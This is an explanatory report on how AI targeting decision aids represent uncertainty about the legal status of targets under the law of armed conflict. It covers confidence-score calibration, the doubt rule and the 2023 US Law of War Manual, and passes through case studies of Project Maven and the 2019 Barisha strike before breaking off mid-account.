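# How targeting decision aids should show uncertainty about legal status

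## What a targeting aid reports and what the law asks

Armed forces use software to help them find, sort and choose targets. A program may pick vehicles out of drone video, rank telephone users by how closely their habits resemble those of known fighters, or match a building to an entry in an intelligence database. Software in this role is a decision aid. It proposes, ranks or describes possible targets, while a person makes the formal decision whether to attack. Specialists usually call it an "AI-enabled decision support system", or AI-DSS. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that the United States credits such systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran.

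The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, sets the rules for how the parties to a war may fight. Under those rules, whether a truck may be attacked depends mainly on who uses it, for what, and when. In this report, object class means the kind of thing a sensor or model reports, such as truck, building or person. Legal status means whether the law permits an attack on that person or object at a given moment. A typical aid displays the object class and a number for the model's confidence in it. That number can be high and correct even when the legal status is in doubt, and the screen does not show that doubt.

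### Decision aids and autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, quoted in Sari (2026), defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A decision aid does not carry out the attack itself. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain that if an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, the attack follows unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by an aid causes harm only if somebody believes the output and acts on it. The safeguard is therefore a person's ability to challenge, correct or disregard the output, which is harder when the aid does not show how uncertain that output is.

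The two technologies are also used in different phases of targeting. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets and drawing up lists, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons are used in carrying out the mission. Armed forces can use aids in every phase, though Blanchard and Bruun regard their use for setting high-level objectives as more aspiration than fact. The same machine can also serve as either technology. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

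Sources disagree about how much an aid leaves to its user. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reports about the Israeli military that aids increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that describing them as mere supplements to human judgment makes them sound more benign than they are. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE says instead that the same military uses the systems only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, and that later stages include corroboration and a review by legal advisers. Both accounts could be true, and the disagreement depends on whether the later reviewers gather their own facts or start from the aid's output and look for reasons to reject it. An omission on the screen does limited damage if reviewers gather their own facts, but it carries over into their review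 if they start from the output.

### Detections, labels, scores and lists

Blanchard and Bruun sort the functions of decision aids into describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (for example, where enemy troops will move) and recommending (nominating a target or a course of action). One system may do any or all of these. The user sees some mixture of five kinds of output. A detection marks a region of an image, often with a box, as containing something of interest. A class label identifies the kind of object. A confidence score is a number that the model attaches to its output. A link may connect the object to a database record, such as a file on a building or a known telephone. A ranked list puts candidates in order, so the user looks at some first and may never reach the others.

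The confidence score looks like a probability but may not be one. In a common design, an image model computes a raw value for each class it knows, then rescales the values so that they add up to one. The score is the winning class's share. This calculation doesn't guarantee that outputs with a score of 0.97 are correct 97 times in 100. The match between stated confidence and actual frequency is called calibration. To check it, a tester collects many outputs with scores near 0.97 and counts how many were correct. The model is well calibrated at that level if about 970 in 1,000 were correct, and overconfident if only 800 were.

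Even when a tester has done the count properly, a calibration result holds only for conditions like those of the test. A model that was well calibrated on summer images may misjudge trucks under snow or camouflage netting. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. If 60 per cent of the vehicles on a road are trucks and a model gives every vehicle a score of 0.60 for "truck", the model is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a truck from a car. Most importantly, calibration concerns only the claim being scored, so a perfectly calibrated score for "truck" can still contain no information about the driver.

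Lawyers and engineers can mean different things by "confidence". In the Asser Institute's *Interview Klaudia Klonowska*, the legal researcher Klaudia Klonowska points out that in international law the word might mean near-certainty that a target is lawful, whereas in machine learning it is a statistical estimate that an object is, say, a tank. The estimate does not always reflect how reliable the system is. Her doctoral thesis, *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War* (2026), draws on interviews with military practitioners and examines attempts to use confidence scores to increase users' trust in AI output. This is an odd use for a measure of uncertainty, which should also lower trust when the evidence warrants it.

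A score also comes without reasons. An opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target ratifies a recommendation without verifying anything. That is fair if the officer sees only the score, but it goes too far if the officer can open the underlying images and reports.

### The legal questions in order

The main treaty is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Its rules on attack amount to a series of tests, and an attack must pass all of them.

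The relevant rule for a person is distinction, under which parties may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Members of the armed forces are combatants, except for medical personnel and chaplains. Civilians are protected from attack "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. A man who fires a mortar in the morning may be a lawful target then and a protected civilian some time after he has gone home, but a photograph of his face would not show the difference. Altiorem's *The use of the Lavender in Gaza and the law of targeting*, a summary of research on facial recognition, states that the technique may help verify a person's identity but cannot determine their legal status.

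Article 52(2) sets a two-part test for whether an object is a military objective, and the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law stresses that both parts must be met. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Its destruction, capture or neutralisation must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank contributes by its nature, a mountain pass by its location, and a school that soldiers have turned into a barracks by its use. Purpose refers to intended future use. Of these four criteria, image recognition is best at judging nature. A correct label therefore answers much of the legal question for a working enemy tank, but very little of it for a truck, a warehouse or a mobile telephone.

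Some people and things also have special protection. Medical units and transports keep theirs unless someone uses them, outside their humanitarian function, for acts harmful to the enemy. A separate article protects historic monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of a people's heritage. With narrow exceptions, the Protocol forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even those that are military objectives, if the attack may release dangerous forces and so cause severe civilian losses. Civil defence organisations, which run shelters and rescue people from rubble, lose protection only after they have ignored a warning from the attacker, and an image of a rescue vehicle cannot show whether anyone gave that warning.

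A combatant can also gain protection from attack within seconds. Article 41 protects a person who is out of combat (*hors de combat*) because he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness, so long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The protection covers anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, to be in that condition.

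The next requirement is proportionality, which applies even when the target is lawful. The Protocol prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Civilian harm and military advantage are different kinds of things, and the treaty provides no common measure for comparing them. Lawyers usually judge proportionality by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time.

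Article 57 requires the attacker to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective without special protection, and choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. A list that ranks targets by military value alone would not compare the danger to civilians.

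In case of doubt, the Protocol presumes that a person is a civilian and that a house, school or similar object is not in military use. States disagree, however, about how much doubt an attacker may have and still attack.

### States outside the Protocol

Several of the states that matter most here are not parties to Protocol I. The encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 ratifications as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the treaty but did not ratify it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. But most of the rules above are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty. Customary law arises from the general practice of states and their belief that the law requires that practice.

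Henckaerts (2005) summarises a large study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which found that the following are custom in both wars between states and civil wars: distinction, the two-part definition of a military objective, proportionality, the duty to verify, the duty to cancel, the protection of medical units and the protection of people out of combat. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, also conclude that state practice establishes proportionality as custom in both kinds of conflict. The study is the ICRC's reading of practice, and some governments and scholars have criticised it. But its finding on the definition of a military objective has direct support. *Military objectives*, by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, records that certain states outside the Protocol accept the definition as custom.

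Customary law does not fully match the treaty. Henckaerts finds it unclear whether the specific ban on attacking dams and nuclear power stations has become custom, although a duty to take particular care has. The duty to choose the least dangerous of several similar targets is only "arguably" custom in civil wars. The study also lists no separate rule presuming civilian status in case of doubt, and Henckaerts says that how to classify a person whose status is in doubt needs clarification. An American or Israeli officer therefore faces almost the same questions as a French one, but with more room for argument about what to do when the answers are uncertain.

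### Five kinds of doubt

"Uncertainty about the target" can mean at least five things. The table illustrates each with a truck that a drone has filmed on a road.

| The doubt | In the case of the truck | What could reduce it | Typical output that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it? | A truck or a bus? | A closer or sharper image | Class label and confidence score |
| Who or whose is it? | An armed group's or a merchant's? | Tracing where it came from, intercepted calls | Link to a database record |
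| What is it used for? | Carrying rockets or flour? | Watching people load and unload it | A category in the record, if there is one |
| Is that still true? | Has the group sold it since the last report? | A fresh look | The date of the last check, if the aid displays it |
| What does the rule mean? | Does bringing flour to fighters make it a military objective? | Legal argument, rulings, agreement among states | None |

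Doubt about whether something is still true is doubt about currency, meaning how recently anyone checked the facts behind a target's status. It applies to each of the other factual answers, since ownership and use both change. This doubt is a particular problem for aids that learn from records. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, observes that their forecasts rest on past behaviour, whereas the law looks to the circumstances ruling at the specific time. A pattern of visits over six months may be excellent evidence about those six months without establishing the target's status now.

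Doubts about class, ownership, use and currency all concern facts, so better observation would help resolve them. Interpretive uncertainty is doubt about what the rule means, and it can remain even when the facts are known. Even if the attacker had a perfect record of the truck, including its owner, its cargo, every journey and every conversation in the cab, two competent lawyers could still disagree about whether the driver was taking a direct part in hostilities. Henckaerts lists several instances of this uncertainty: the meaning of direct participation, the balance between military advantage and civilian loss, and, in civil wars, whether members of an armed opposition group may lawfully be attacked because of their membership or are civilians who lose protection only while they take part in the fighting.

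One could still put a number on an interpretive doubt, such as a 70 per cent chance that a court would accept a given reading of the law, but it would behave differently from a factual probability. If 100 trucks each have an independent 70 per cent chance of carrying rockets, about 70 of them will carry rockets, and treating all 100 as rocket carriers will be wrong in about 30 cases. If 100 trucks certainly carry flour to fighters, and there is a 70 per cent chance that the law allows attacks on such trucks, either all 100 attacks are lawful in that respect or none is. A mistaken reading of the law affects every target chosen on the basis of that reading, and sensors cannot detect the mistake.

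Somebody has to decide which people and things count as lawful targets before a program can search for them. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* divides the use of an aid into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage. If the people who configure an aid decide that anyone on an armed group's payroll is a target, the categories hide that choice from the aid's users. An accountant appears on the screen under the same label as a rocket crew, and the score beside the accountant's name measures how well the accountant fits the category.

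### A truck at a warehouse

An invented case shows how the factual doubts combine. A drone films a truck beside a warehouse in a town where an armed group operates. The aid labels the object "truck" with a confidence score of 0.97; assume that the score is well calibrated. Analysts judge that, if the object is a truck, the chance that it belongs to the armed group is 0.80. If it is a truck and does belong to the group, they put the chance that the building is in military use now at 0.70. The probability that the whole account is true is the product:

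P(truck) × P(group's, given truck) × P(military use now, given the group's truck) = 0.97 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 0.54

The screen shows 97%.

In 1,000 situations like this one, 970 of the objects are trucks. Of those, 776 belong to the group, and about 543 of the 776 stand beside a building in current military use. The account fails in the other 457 cases. In 30 the object is not a truck, in 194 the truck belongs to somebody else, and in 233 the group's truck is beside a building with no current military use. More than nine in ten failures therefore come from doubts that the confidence score does not cover. A flawless recognition model would raise the product only from 0.54 to 0.56. Better information about the building that raised the last factor from 0.70 to 0.90 would bring the product to about 0.70.

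Each factor has to be conditional on the ones before it, because the facts are connected. Suppose the group uses only one in five of the town's warehouses. An analyst who used 0.20 as the last factor would get a product of about 0.16, but would be ignoring that the group's trucks tend to visit the group's warehouses. If 0.97, 0.80 and 0.70 were instead estimated without regard to one another, multiplying them would be valid only if the three facts were independent. Without that assumption, the probability that all three are true could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.70.

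Counting the same evidence twice causes another error. Analysts may attribute the truck to the group because it is parked at a suspect warehouse, and then suspect the warehouse because the group's truck is parked there. Both numbers rise because of a single observation. An aid that imports the two judgments from separate databases could easily hide this circular reasoning.

Even when calculated correctly, 0.54 is the probability of one particular account, which is not quite the probability that the building is in military use. The group might be using the warehouse even if the truck belongs to a baker. If that were true in one in ten of the 224 cases where the object is not the group's truck, the probability that the building is in military use would be about 0.57. An aid that displayed a combined number would have to show what the number referred to, and whether the proposed target was the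 truck or the building.

The 0.54 is not a legal answer either. The Protocol sets no percentage at which an attack becomes lawful, and in case of doubt it presumes that a building normally in civilian use is not in military use. On any ordinary reading, 0.54 looks like doubt. Even 0.95 would not settle the matter, because military use is only part of the test in Article 52(2), which also requires a definite military advantage from the attack. If the building holds flour for the group's fighters, the interpretive question returns, and the product has no factor for it. The product also has no factor for the people inside. The result is 0.54 whether the warehouse is empty or forty workers are asleep in it, although proportionality may depend on that difference. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns against letting statistical outputs replace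 legal assessment.

The duty to verify also depends on what the attacker can still find out. If the truck is about to leave and there is no other source of information, 0.54 may be the best estimate available, and the commander has to decide whether to hold fire using it. The same estimate is a reason to keep watching if a drone can stay overhead for another hour and film the unloading.

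## How sure an attacker must be: the doubt rule and the 2023 US manual

When a commander must decide on an attack while a target's status is still in doubt, two sentences of Additional Protocol I apply, which lawyers call the doubt rule. Under Article 50(1), anyone whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If it is unclear whether the enemy has put such an object to military use, the attacker must presume that the enemy has not. Neither sentence specifies how much doubt triggers the rule.

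The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, stated in its 2015 military manual that customary law contained no such presumption. It reversed that position in July 2023. The change set off an unusually open debate among military lawyers about how sure an attacker must be, much of it in Articles of War, a blog of the Lieber Institute at West Point.

### What the treaty covers

Nasu and Watts (2023), in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, point out that the rule on objects leaves out means of transport and communications facilities, which do not ordinarily serve only civilian purposes. The rule also concerns only an object's current use, not its location or intended future use. On that reading, no presumption covers the truck at the warehouse, although Article 50(1) covers its driver. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, accept this limit in the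 text but consider it self-evident that doubt can rule out attacks on other objects too.

Nasu and Watts found in the conference records that the two articles use different verbs because the drafters replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the article on people. The drafters wanted to avoid confusion with a separate presumption about prisoners of war, and some delegations wanted wording that a soldier could easily understand. Nasu and Watts infer that the drafters never intended a courtroom presumption, with burdens and standards of proof, for decisions in combat.

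States have mostly copied the treaty into their own manuals. Van Coller (2023), in *Redefining Doubt*, found nearly the same wording on people in the manuals of Russia, Ukraine, South Africa and Sweden. Israel has not joined the Protocol but also tells its forces to assume that a doubtful object is not a military target. Under Britain's manual, the rule applies only when there is "substantial doubt". When Britain ratified the Protocol, it added that the rule applies only if doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the duty to protect the commander's own troops or military position. France made a similar declaration about troops and military position when it joined. Norway's manual, as Nasu and Watts describe it, has attackers weigh the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

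The best-known judicial test comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. In 2003 a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that an attacker may not target a person when it is "not reasonable to believe", given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. The attacker therefore needs a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant, and having no particular reason to think the person is a civilian would not be enough. But the chamber did not explain how strong the belief must be, and a reasonable person can believe something with 70 per cent confidence or with 99 per cent.

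### The American manual before and after July 2023

The US Department of Defense issued its Law of War Manual in 2015 as legal guidance for all its forces. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, the department originally asserted that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status for people or objects. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to mix their forces with civilians. The same passage remained in the December 2016 edition, which was current until 2023.

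Academics criticized the passage from the start, and members of Congress joined them. In March 2022 the department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, promised a congressional committee she would review it. The revised manual came out on 31 July 2023. In its press release, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the department called the presumption a "legal duty".

| | December 2016 text | July 2023 text |
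|---|---|---|
| Starting point | "no legal presumption of civilian status exists" | Commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates a military objective |
| Attacking despite doubt | No rule inhibits commanders from acting on the available information | Allowed "even if they have some doubt", given good faith, feasible precautions and steps to reduce civilian harm |
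| Speculation | Not a sufficient basis for attack | Not a sufficient basis; a man's being of military age is not enough by itself |
| Belief required | Good faith, based on the information available | An "honest and genuine belief" and professional judgment, with no "fixed standard of evidence or proof" |
| Verification | No section devoted to it | A new section with examples of feasible precautions |

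The change is smaller than the reversal in the first row suggests. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, observes that both editions required some information pointing to a military objective before an attack, and that the amount needed seems to be the same. The person in the drone video had no presumed status under the old text but is presumed to be a protected civilian under the new one. Voss expects this presumption to have some psychological effect on how officers handle doubt. The more practical gain may be in verification, where the 2023 examples include reviewing the reliability of the supporting information, checking lists of protected sites, and rechecking previously approved targets at reasonable intervals.

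The 2023 wording appears still to stand in late 2026. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) and a 2026 analysis in Lawfare both rely on it as the manual's current text. In late November 2026, none of the newest entries in Just Security's archive on the *Law of War Manual* was about a later revision. This evidence comes from commentators, not the department. Even with the same wording, the presumption could lose force if military lawyers required little evidence to overcome it. Modirzadeh (2025) describes an effort among American military lawyers preparing for large-scale war to narrow the law's reach, so that it does not impose what they see as unsustainable limits on commanders.

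### Whether the presumption reflects law and practice

The revision's defenders argue that American forces already worked this way. Schmitt (2023), in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack*, cites the Army and Marine Corps handbook of 2019, which tells troops to treat a person or object as civilian when its status is in doubt. Brian Cox, a retired Army lawyer, disagrees in the second part of *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (2023). Cox stresses that the same paragraph of the handbook gives "operational and policy reasons" for the practice and describes it as more restrictive than the law requires. Cox is right about the wording, so while the handbook is good evidence that American commanders could accept the practice, it is poor evidence that they thought the law required it.

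The evidence that the presumption is customary law is stronger for objects than for people. In 1999 the United States joined a treaty on mines and booby traps that repeats the presumption of Article 52(3) almost word for word. The government's letter submitting the treaty to the Senate described the surrounding prohibition as already part of customary law for all weapons. Schmitt takes this as American acceptance of the presumption. Voss is more cautious because the letter does not explicitly mention the presumption and concerns objects, not people. For people, Schmitt relies on the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2004 appeal judgment in Blaškić, which treated Article 50(1) as customary law. Nasu and Watts consider the matter unsettled because states seldom reveal their targeting practice or their legal reasons for it.

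### Whether it can work without a standard of proof

A more practical objection is that a presumption means little without a standard for overcoming it. Corn (2023), in *What's In a Presumption?*, draws a comparison with the presumption of innocence, which would give a jury almost no guidance if the judge did not also explain how strong the proof of guilt must be. Corn, a law professor and former Army intelligence officer, says that in his experience commanders never simply assumed that a target was legitimate. He accepts the caution and its value, but argues that officers who must apply a presumption deserve to know how much information rebuts it. Cox agrees in the first part of *Practical Concerns*, arguing that no lawyer could responsibly tell a commander to presume civilian status in case of doubt, which almost always exists, without being able to say how much certainty is enough.

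But the 2016 manual didn't set a threshold for how sure an attacker must be either. An officer given a 0.54 probability that a warehouse was in military use had to decide in good faith whether that was enough. This gap in the law of targeting existed before the department adopted the word "presume".

Cox proposes to fill the gap from the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Its war crime of attacking civilians requires intent and knowledge, so an attacker must be aware that the target is civilian. This is a clear standard for when a court may convict somebody, but not for how sure an attacker must be before firing. An attacker who knows nothing about a man on a road is not aware that he is a civilian, so this test alone would allow the attacker to fire. Yet Cox himself calls advice to attack without any information "unthinkable". He also concedes that less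 serious violations of the law could exist below the criminal threshold, which is where the doubt rule operates.

Nasu and Watts fear that troops will hesitate. They object that the manual's presumption, unlike the treaty's, is not limited to cases of doubt, so soldiers must begin by seeing everything around them as civilian. Schmitt acknowledges some risk of overcaution but expects training to contain it. Voss describes the opposite worry, that decision-makers will exploit a vague standard because nobody can effectively enforce it. There is no published evidence yet of either effect.

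### Honest belief and reasonable belief

The 2023 text requires an honest belief under the heading "Good Faith" and then discusses what is reasonable. Corn imagines a commander who sincerely thinks he is attacking a military objective when no reasonable commander would have thought so on the same facts. He has complied if good faith is the whole standard, but if the standard is reasonableness, he has broken the law and may be guilty of manslaughter under American military law. Voss reads the manual as requiring both honesty and reasonableness, which fits Galić and better explains the ban on speculation.

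The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, writing about mistakes of fact in the use of lethal force, likewise separates honest mistakes from those that are both honest and reasonable. *When Intelligence Fails* applies this difference to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. In its analysis, an attack on what is in fact a civilian object violates distinction on its face, though the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief as compliance. A sincere but negligent belief does not make the attack lawful, even if it may reduce the attacker's culpability.

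An officer who sees a score of 0.97 from a decision aid will usually believe it, so the requirement of honest belief is easy to meet and we learn little when it is met. Whether the belief is reasonable depends on what the score measures, how the developers tested it, and whether the officer had time to check anything else.

### One threshold or many

Armed forces have used many standards for how certain an attacker must be. Schmitt lists "positive identification", the "reasonable certainty" of an American rules-of-engagement card in Iraq, and the "near certainty" that the United States required for counterterrorism strikes. In 2016 Schmitt, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman suggested that the presumption of civilian status should hold if the officer has little or no reason to think the person is an enemy, if most of the evidence suggests the person is a civilian, or if the officer is not "fairly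 confident" that the target is lawful. The last condition is the most demanding and would probably decide most hard cases.

Corn has proposed tying the amount of information needed to justify an attack to the type of operation. Some settings would require less than others, but commanders would have some guidance about what was needed in each. His critics replied that reasonableness is as precise as the law can get. Both sides require objective facts to justify an attack.

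Schmitt and Schauss propose a cognitive framework, meaning a way of thinking through a decision, in place of a single threshold of certainty that every attacker must meet. They write it partly as formulas to show how its variables depend on each other, but they deliberately set no threshold and warn against using the formulas mechanically. The main idea, in Schmitt's later account, is that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. The attacker must discount that value for the chance that the weapon will fail to cause the intended damage and the chance that the damage will fail to produce the intended effect, and weigh the result against the harm that would follow if the target turned out to be civilian.

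The legal philosopher Adil Haque starts from morality instead. In his view, killing an innocent person is harder to justify than failing to prevent a death, so soldiers need strong grounds before they fire and should accept some added danger to themselves to obtain them. Schmitt's approach lets a target's military value lower the certainty required, while Haque's limits how far it can be lowered.

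### A simple decision rule

Elementary decision theory makes the disagreement easier to see. Let *p* be the probability that the target is lawful, *L* the loss from attacking a civilian, and *G* the loss from sparing a lawful target. An attack goes wrong only if the target is civilian, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. Holding fire goes wrong only if the target is lawful, so its expected loss is *pG*. Attacking has the smaller expected loss when

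(1 − *p*)*L* < *pG*

Adding *pL* to both sides gives *L* < *p*(*L* + *G*), and therefore

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

If attacking a civilian is nine times as bad as sparing a lawful target, then *L* = 9*G* and the threshold is 0.9.

| Loss from attacking a civilian, compared with sparing a lawful target | Threshold for *p* | Mistakes in 1,000 attacks exactly at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 500 |
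| 4 times as great | 0.80 | 200 |
| 9 times as great | 0.90 | 100 |
| 19 times as great | 0.95 | 50 |
| 99 times as great | 0.99 | 10 |

The rule can also be used to infer from a decision how bad the attacker considers each kind of error. Attacking the warehouse at a 0.54 probability that it is military makes sense only if the attacker thinks hitting a civilian building is less than about 1.2 times as bad as leaving a military one alone, a view few commanders would state openly.

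Three of the circumstances that the 2023 manual lists as relevant to a reasonable judgment fit into the formula. The risk to civilians from an erroneous decision belongs in *L*, and the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage belong in *G*. This explains why Schmitt's threshold moves. If *L* is 9 and *G* is 1, the threshold is 0.9. If the target becomes twice as valuable, *G* rises to 2 and the threshold drops to 9/11, or about 0.82. If the weapon has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the original target, and destroying it has a 50 per cent chance of helping, *G* shrinks to 0.4 and the threshold rises to about 0.96.

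A fixed cut-off on a score hides this calculation. Even if the score is well calibrated, a cut-off of 0.9 sets the loss from a mistake at nine times the loss from restraint for every target, whether the person is alone in a field or the only doctor in a town. Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza for likely membership of armed groups, reportedly used such a cut-off.

### What the formula leaves out

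The rule does not account for the manual's remaining circumstance, the time and resources reasonably available, because it offers only two choices, attack or spare. The duty to verify adds a third, which is to keep looking, so an attacker can be above the threshold and still have no good excuse for attacking now. Take *p* = 0.92 with the same losses of 9 and 1. Attacking has an expected loss of 0.72, against 0.92 for holding fire. Suppose that another hour of watching would settle the target's status for certain, with a 10 per cent chance that a lawful target escapes during that hour. The expected loss from waiting is 0.92 × 0.10 × 1, or 0.092. In 1,000 such cases, attacking at once would hit 80 civilian targets, while waiting would hit none and let 92 lawful targets escape. With these losses, waiting is better until the chance of escape reaches about 78 per cent.

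A single probability also leaves out the quality of the evidence. One truck may score 0.9 because analysts followed it from a rocket store and two independent sources named its driver. Another may score 0.9 because nine in ten trucks on that road belong to the armed group. Nobody has learned anything about the second truck in particular, and one new photograph could overturn the estimate. Similarly, military age and male sex are not sufficient grounds under the manual. A feature shared by a whole population is weak support for killing one member of it. A base rate (the share of a population that has the property in question) still belongs in any estimate of *p*, but it doesn't show what the attacker knows about this target.

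A bigger difficulty is that, under the formula, a large enough loss from sparing a target can justify an attack despite almost any doubt. If the loss from sparing a very senior commander is nine times the loss from killing a civilian, the threshold falls to 0.1, and the rule would favour killing a man who was 90 per cent likely to be somebody else. Nobody could reasonably believe that he was the commander, so the attack would fail the Galić test however important the commander was. A right not to be attacked limits such trade-offs. One can add a floor to the formula, for example by forbidding any attack below 0.8, but that floor has to come from law or from an argument like Haque's.

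The rule also doesn't account for bystanders, such as the workers asleep in the warehouse, because it assumes that attacking a lawful target causes no loss. An attacker has to consider them separately, when assessing proportionality. Schmitt says that his account of uncertainty covers only target verification.

These gaps help explain why none of the manuals in van Coller's survey sets a percentage. Voss argues that nobody can fix the acceptable level of doubt before an operation, because it depends on the specific circumstances, and that commanders cannot in practice quantify the values involved. A footnote in the US manual also warns against applying the rules of evidence used in legal proceedings. Another reason is probably political, since a government that published a threshold of 0.9 would be announcing that it might accept 100 mistaken attacks in every 1,000. A number would also be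 hard to enforce. Two analysts watching the same video could report 0.85 and 0.95, and an officer under pressure would soon learn what figure to report to get a strike approved.

### What an aid would have to supply

A commander who must form a reasonable belief needs to know the grounds for it. At the warehouse, these would include who linked the truck to the armed group, from what source, and when anybody last saw military activity in the building. The commander also needs to know what doubts remain, such as that nobody has seen the cargo, and whether another hour of watching could remove them. A single score includes none of this information. Even if the score were a perfect estimate of *p*, the commander would still have to judge *L* and *G* and decide whether to look again.

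The aid's reliability is one of the grounds for an attacker's judgment. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that once armed forces build an aid into targeting, the duty to verify must include measures to ensure that the aid is accurate and reliable. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) connects the quality of intelligence analysis to legal judgments about whether the target is a military objective, whether the attack is proportionate, and which precautions will be effective. An officer who cannot find out how often an aid is wrong about targets like the one on the screen may sincerely trust its output but has little basis for calling that trust reasonable.

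## Barisha 2019 and Kabul 2021: vehicles correctly seen, occupants wrongly judged

American forces attacked a van in Syria in October 2019 and a car in Afghanistan in August 2021. A computer model reportedly helped to find the van, while people found and followed the car without one. In both cases "vehicle" was the right label. The dispute over the Syrian strike and the admitted mistake in the Afghan one concern what the attackers inferred about the occupants from where they went, how they moved and what they carried. Both strikes took place while the US manual still denied any legal presumption of civilian status.

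### Project Maven's first models

The US Defense Department approved Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who published a book on Maven that year, describes the problem the project addressed. In one case, five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Maven's computer vision picked out objects on the screen and labelled them. The Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of intelligence on one map, came later.

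*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. It later helped at times, as when an algorithm noticed somebody hiding in bushes during a raid whom no human screener had seen, but more than half of its detections were wrong. Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), mentions clouds labelled as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan in 2018, trees labelled as people. It also describes a more encouraging test. Just before a drone strike, an analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view, and Maven found him on the same video in less than a second.

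Published accuracy figures for these models vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats an early report of about 80 per cent accuracy on people, vehicles and buildings, a week into combat trials. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays Manson's figures of below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10. Terrain explains part of the gap, but "accuracy" can also mean different things. Suppose a video contains 100 vehicles, and a model flags 80 of them along with 120 rocks and shadows. It has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 60 per cent of its detections are wrong. A commander needs both numbers to judge how much the model misses and how far to trust its detections.

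### Barisha, 26 October 2019

On the night US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, a farm labourer, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, was riding home from an olive press through the village of Barisha. Two friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were giving him a lift in their van. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack on it. The cousins died. Barakat lost his right hand, and surgeons later amputated part of the arm.

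NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the sequence from a redacted copy of the military's 2020 report on the incident, which NPR sued to obtain. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach an intersection where US forces had fought combatants moments before. The van turned towards the compound, with ground troops about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres without anyone trying to ward it off. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, and US forces struck it when it kept going. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

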